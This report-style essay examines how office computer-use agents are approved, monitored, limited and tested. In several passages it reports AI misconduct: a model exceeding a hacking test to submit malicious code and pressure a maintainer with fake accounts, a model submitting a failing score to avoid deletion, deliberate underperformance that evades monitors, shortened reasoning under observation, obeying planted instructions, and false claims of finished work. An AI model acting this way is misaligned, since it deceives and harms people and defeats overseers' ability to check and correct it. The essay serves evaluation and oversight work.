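In a second group, a model chose which actions needed the person's approval. It flagged all seven unneeded actions and described them plainly, but people still approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" 81% of the time. They then approved two thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of unneeded actions overall.

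These figures make approval look somewhat worse than it is. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't require the call, but a traveller might welcome it, and by approving it they arguably authorised it. Only 35% let the agent read their private messages, which is still a lot given that it had no need to. But they were playing a role, and some would probably have been more protective of their own messages. However, an employee can't authorise everything. If she lets the agent read a colleague's salary, her approval doesn't make that acceptable to the colleague.

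Approval therefore works best for a few important decisions that a person can understand quickly. Commercial agents often don't let users limit approval to such decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, suggests that the agent should finish all the preparation before asking for approval, so that the person approves a concrete result. The employee buying a chair would see one completed order instead of answering a question on every page. But the guide's sample instructions tell the model it needs no permission for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". That could encourage the broad reading of permission that OpenAI blames for much of its agents' misbehaviour in coding.

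### Monitoring in production

Since September 2026, OpenAI has monitored GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools in the company's products, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, such as sending out sensitive data or making destructive changes. In ChatGPT and Codex, the system can pause the task and ask the user to review it.

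Developers who connect their own software to Astra get less help. The system can stop a conversation only if it can recognise it from one request to the next, and the developer has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Otherwise, the system only sends an alert, if the developer has set up a way to receive one.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a developer guide, explains that the checks run alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the system flags it. Stopping the agent does not undo the action. If the agent in the purchase example paid the wrong account, the money might already be gone. Monitoring is more useful against harm that builds up, such as an agent deleting thousands of customer records one at a time.

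Monitoring also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI warns that this can happen to tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially long ones. Longer tasks give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The prompt-injection monitor in Operator, an older OpenAI system, wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about 0.34%. If false alarms were independent, an agent that viewed 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.9966^{100} \approx 0.29$). After an interruption, someone has to check how far the agent got, for example whether it placed an order before the pause.

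Monitoring reduces privacy because the monitor has to examine much of what the agent sees and does. For an office agent, that may include colleagues' messages, salaries and customers' bank details. The provider already receives this material to run the model, but monitoring adds another use for it, and anyone who investigates an alert needs a record of what happened. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their content. Their alerts may not include a reason, so they have to keep their own records if they want to investigate. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen monitoring while protecting customers' privacy.

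OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The company regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

### Managing an agent like an employee

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that agents should eventually be trustworthy enough to have the same permissions as employees, but were not yet. In October, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised.

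The comparison is useful because companies already protect themselves against their own staff. They give a new accountant only the access the job requires, have a second person approve large payments, and keep records of who did what. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends some of these rules to software. It tells organisations to give users, and the processes that act for them, only the access their tasks require, and to link each such process to an identified user. These rules predate today's computer-use agents but fit them well. For the agent that buys the chair, they would mean a narrow set of permissions and a record of which employee it was working for.

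An agent works faster than an employee, though. Answering the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person more than an hour and a half at eight seconds each. A manager who checks work every Friday might find that a clerk has repeated a mistake a few dozen times, while an agent could have repeated it thousands of times by then.

A company can also run many copies of the same agent. If one of fifty employees misreads the expenses policy, a colleague will probably notice, but fifty copies of a model are likely to misread it in the same way. For the same reason, a second copy of the model is a poor substitute for the second person who approves large payments.

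An employee who steals from the company can lose their job, be sued or go to prison, and most employees know this. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so a company can't count on deterrence and has to rely more on limiting access. The company also needs to make a particular person responsible for each agent, with the authority to change its permissions, respond to alerts and shut it down.

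## What an evaluation of a general computer-use agent must cover

The person responsible for an agent needs to know how it is likely to behave before giving it access to anything important. A tester can learn this about a narrow program by sampling. For example, a spam filter labels each email as spam or not spam, so its results on ten thousand typical emails are a good guide to the next ten thousand.

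A computer-use agent can take almost any action on a computer, in almost any order. If it had only 20 controls to choose from at each step, a 30-step task would allow $20^{30}$, or about $10^{39}$, different sequences. Nearly all of these are pointless and don't need testing, but the harmful ones are still too many and too varied to list, so a fixed set of tasks covers only the situations its developers thought of. For example, an agent that files a hundred expense claims correctly may still reveal an employee's salary to a colleague who emails to ask for it.

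Passing a test is a limited guide to what an agent will do next time. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu and colleagues compared the steps agents took on clean and noisy versions of the same task. Even when an agent completed both versions, turning one sequence of steps into the other took roughly 81 edits per 100 steps. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but each new route gives the agent new chances to do harm.

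### Thirteen kinds of behaviour

The table lists what an evaluation of an office agent would have to cover, with a rough judgement of how well existing tests cover each item. "Good" means several groups have tests with dependable checks, "weak" means the tests are few or narrow, and "none" means no public test seems to exist.

| Behaviour | Example of a failure | Tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
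| Finishing the work | Leaves out one of five receipts | Good | Work that lasts for weeks or involves colleagues |
| Asking when unsure | Guesses which Anna to write to | Weak | Few tasks require a question |
| Reporting honestly | Reports an email as sent when it is still a draft | Weak | Office work, since most tests use coding |
| Protecting secrets | Attaches a salary list to a client's report | Weak | Secrets that nobody has labelled |
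| Spending and making commitments | Signs a two-year contract to meet a one-month need | Weak | Contracts and promises |
| Dealing with other people | Lets a supplier believe it is human | Weak | Pressure and unfair treatment |
| Refusing harm | Tracks a user's former partner | Good | Harm spread over harmless steps |
| Resisting planted instructions | Forwards messages because of a line in an email | Good | New kinds of attack |
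| Avoiding damage | Overwrites the only copy of a report | Good | Hazards that no tester thought of |
| Respecting authority | Uses a colleague's saved password | Weak | Unwritten limits in ordinary offices |
| Accepting correction | Carries on after the user tells it to stop | Weak | Interruptions halfway through a long task |
| Working with other agents | Obeys a message from an unknown agent | Weak | Agents that work for the same user |
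| Hidden sabotage or underperformance | Does a task badly on purpose | None for office work | Telling it apart from a mistake |

A good rating means that researchers can measure a behavior well, not that agents behave well. For example, researchers can measure resistance to planted instructions fairly well, and their measurements show that determined attackers still succeed.

### Honesty, other people and other agents

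OpenAI tests whether its models describe their own work truthfully. One test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as that the model checked something it didn't or that work is continuing in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and the model should say so in its answer. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both models ran without the standard instructions OpenAI uses in its products to discourage deception, so they may do better in those products.

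Office agents need a similar test, because a user who reads only the final message can't tell a finished job from an imitation, such as the architectural picture that GPT-5.5 made with an image generator. Developers could add such a test to existing benchmarks with little extra work. The checker already tests whether three emails are in the sent folder, so it would only have to compare the result with the agent's statement that it sent them.

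An agent's conduct towards other people is harder to test. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. This matters for office agents because Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that most of the 30 widely used agents they examined don't disclose by default that they are AI.

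An agent can admit to being an AI and still treat people badly. AISI (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its hacking test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, so it learned about the model's treatment of strangers by accident. A deliberate test might ask an agent to collect an overdue payment from a small supplier and check whether it invents a deadline or threatens legal action that nobody has approved. Another AI model would have to play the supplier, and it might not react to a threat as a worried person would.

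OpenAI has also begun to test how its agents respond to strangers' agents. It gave an agent a browsing task without an internet connection and left a simulated message board where the agent could find it. The messages encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI says its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user, which it had noticed in internal testing. Companies are likely to encounter that case first, when they run several agents on one project.

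Hidden underperformance may be the hardest behaviour to test, because deliberately bad work can look exactly like an honest mistake. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. OpenAI found that when it instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect this. That result doesn't show whether Astra would underperform without being told to. AISI tested for this by having Astra assist with simulated AI safety research, and found no sabotage. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on something like bookkeeping.

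### The conditions that change behaviour

An agent may behave well in one setting and badly in another, so the tester also has to vary the circumstances. At least five matter:

- The application makes a difference, since planted instructions worked on Claude Fable 5.1 more often through a graphical interface than in coding.
- The stakes matter because an agent that sensibly guesses which font a user wants shouldn't guess which bank account to pay.
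- Duration matters because OpenAI's always-on agents broke more limits after ten intervening tasks than after five.
- Supervision can change what the agent reveals. OpenAI found that telling Astra a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less of it.
- The account determines what a mistake can reach, and an administrator's login may also remove the "access denied" message that would have made the agent stop.

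Suppose the tester chooses five applications, three levels of stakes, short and long tasks, supervised and unsupervised work, and both the user's account and the agent's own. That gives $5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 120$ combinations. A real office may use dozens of applications, which would give many more.

### What full coverage would cost

Ten of the thirteen behaviours suit a strict limit on failures. The other three are finishing work and asking questions, where agents still fail too often for such a limit to make sense, and avoiding hidden sabotage, because a tester can't reliably recognise a run that is free of it. The ten behaviours, each in 120 combinations, make 1,200 cells.

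Suppose the tester wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate in a cell is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure would be $0.999^n$. The tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

That is about 3,000 runs per cell, or 3.6 million in total. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $26 to $72 per attempt on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so at those rates the model fees would be between $94 million and $259 million.

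The tester could reduce this cost by testing several behaviours in each run. If every run tested all ten, the cost would fall to between $9 million and $26 million. But a task tests an agent's care with money only if the agent has a chance to spend some, and a task that could test all ten behaviours would look very artificial. The tester could also choose 15 of the 120 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. This would cut the cost by seven eighths, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a long, unsupervised task under an administrator's login.

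An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure ($0.9995^{3000} \approx 0.22$). After one failure, the tester would need about 4,750 runs in total to support the same conclusion, which raises the cost. The tests would also have to be repeated, and paid for again, with each new model.

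The confidence figure also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face in that cell, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as their number. If the tester runs one expense claim 3,000 times, the result applies only to that claim.

### Choosing what to test

An evaluation can sample its tasks from the work people do. OpenAI's GDPval started from 44 occupations, and *OSWORLD 2.0* covers seven professional fields. This helps an employer judge how useful an agent would be, but real workflows are hard to collect because they often contain sensitive data. *OSWORLD 2.0* tried questionnaires, but few responses led to usable tasks, partly because people misjudged how complex a task should be. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files and combine unrelated operations. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the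 tasks in the finished benchmark, so the mix doesn't match how most office workers spend their time.

Ordinary tasks also rarely put an agent in a situation where it is likely to do harm. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan) defines an unsafe action as one with consequential side effects beyond what the task requires. Its examples include exposing information, making an outside commitment, running untrusted content, acting on the wrong target and using a needlessly broad operation. A tester can start from harms like these and build a trap around each, so that every run provides evidence about a harm that might otherwise come up once in a thousand tasks. However, the test covers only the traps its designers thought of.

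Automated search can find some of the others. *OSGuard* changes only the computer, while AutoElicit, the method in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), changes the instruction. It starts with a harmless request and repeatedly adjusts the wording based on what the agent does. For example, a search might begin with "tidy the shared folder" and arrive at "tidy the shared folder so that only this year's files are left", which leads the agent to delete the company's tax records. An ordinary employee might make either request. The study consistently found harmful behaviour in leading agents, which shows that it can occur without an attacker or a malicious user. Because the search looks for failures on purpose, the number it finds doesn't show how often they happen in normal use. Finding none doesn't prove the agent is safe either, since the search may have missed some.

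These methods can complement one another. Let $P(s)$ be the share of real tasks that contain situation $s$, and $F(s)$ the agent's failure rate in that situation. If no task contains more than one such situation, the overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_s P(s)\,F(s).$$

Suppose an agent shares the wrong file in 4% of tests that include a confidential file with a misleading name. If one real task in 200 includes such a file, this situation adds $0.04 \times \frac{1}{200}$, or one failure in 5,000 tasks, to the overall failure rate. Tests built from harms can estimate $F(s)$, the failure rate in a situation, and automated search can suggest situations to add to the list. Only records of real use can give a good estimate of $P(s)$, how often a situation occurs.

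### Replaying real work

OpenAI used such records in its Codex simulation, in which Sol and Astra redid the last part of 54,218 tasks from its staff. It chose tasks for which it could reconstruct the conversation and the files. A language model stood in for the outside tools and could run code in a copy of the workspace. The monitor read each model's reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

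Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to put down to chance. All were at level 3. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for behaviour that belongs to a broader harmful plan. Lower-level flags, mostly for things like overstated confidence or claims of success, were much more common, occurring in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A person with access to the real systems might have identified the real runs more often.

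The simulation's great advantage is that nobody had to imagine the situations. But all the tasks came from one company, and OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use more than about its customers. Each conversation also began with work done by an earlier model, so the test couldn't show what happens when Astra builds on its own mistakes for several hours. The test is also small compared with the number of runs calculated earlier. Spread evenly over 120 combinations of conditions, it would provide about 450 runs for each. Even if all 450 finished without a failure, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 150 for that combination.

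According to AI Brief (2026), a news digest, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5 series and found that an earlier version of the method was typically off by a factor of 1.5 when predicting how often a behaviour would occur. If it predicted 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the true figure might be 7 or 15. If the method works as well for agents as for conversations, that is accurate enough to choose between two models that differ as much as Sol and Astra.

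### When the model suspects a test

All these methods except replay tend to produce situations that look like tests, and current models often notice. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can mislead testers because the model may behave better than it would in normal use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers its tests of models before their release. One of these tests examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The test therefore provided almost no evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently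 as a result.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing evaluation awareness made models do more covert harm, while adding it made them do less. If so, test scores would make a model look safer than it is. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of runs at its extra-high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

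A tester could discard the runs in which the model suspected a test. OpenAI did something similar with the Codex simulation, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. After OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better result. However, the most tempting tasks also look most like tests, so discarding them may remove the cases that matter most.

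A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. IAPS cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings. With that access, they can suppress the model's representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

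Anthropic already looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal states. Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the safety scores.

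A model that believes nothing is real may instead be less careful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

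### What developers disclose

An employer usually can't run these tests and has to rely on what developers publish. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents up to the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. According to the AI Agent Index website, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent.

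A developer with a blank entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four developers replied with substantive comments. They also left out evaluations of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish much more, and the system cards from autumn 2026 are more detailed than anything the index could have included. But a model's results may not carry over to a product with its own harness, permissions and instructions. An employer who buys an agent from a smaller company may therefore find a long safety report on the model but none on the product.

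### Testing after release

Real use presents an agent with situations that nobody listed in advance, and it doesn't look like a test. It also provides many cases quickly, since a product that handles 10,000 tasks a day passes 3,000 within hours. But failures in real use affect real people, so a developer still has to rule out the worst ones first. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and then restricts access for an initial period before wider internal release.

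Keeping records lets a developer look again for failures it missed. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, it found only three of Claude's four break-ins into real companies' systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts, and the fourth break-in, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. That discovery prompted a wider search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. The transcripts were mostly from tests and training, which Anthropic was free to search. Customers' records are more sensitive, and some customers don't allow the provider to keep them.

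An employer can do a smaller version of this with its own records. Each month, a reviewer could choose 300 completed tasks at random and compare what the agent reported with the sent emails, payments and changed files. If the reviewer finds no failures, the employer can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1% that month. If the reviewer would notice only half of the failures, the limit is about 2%.
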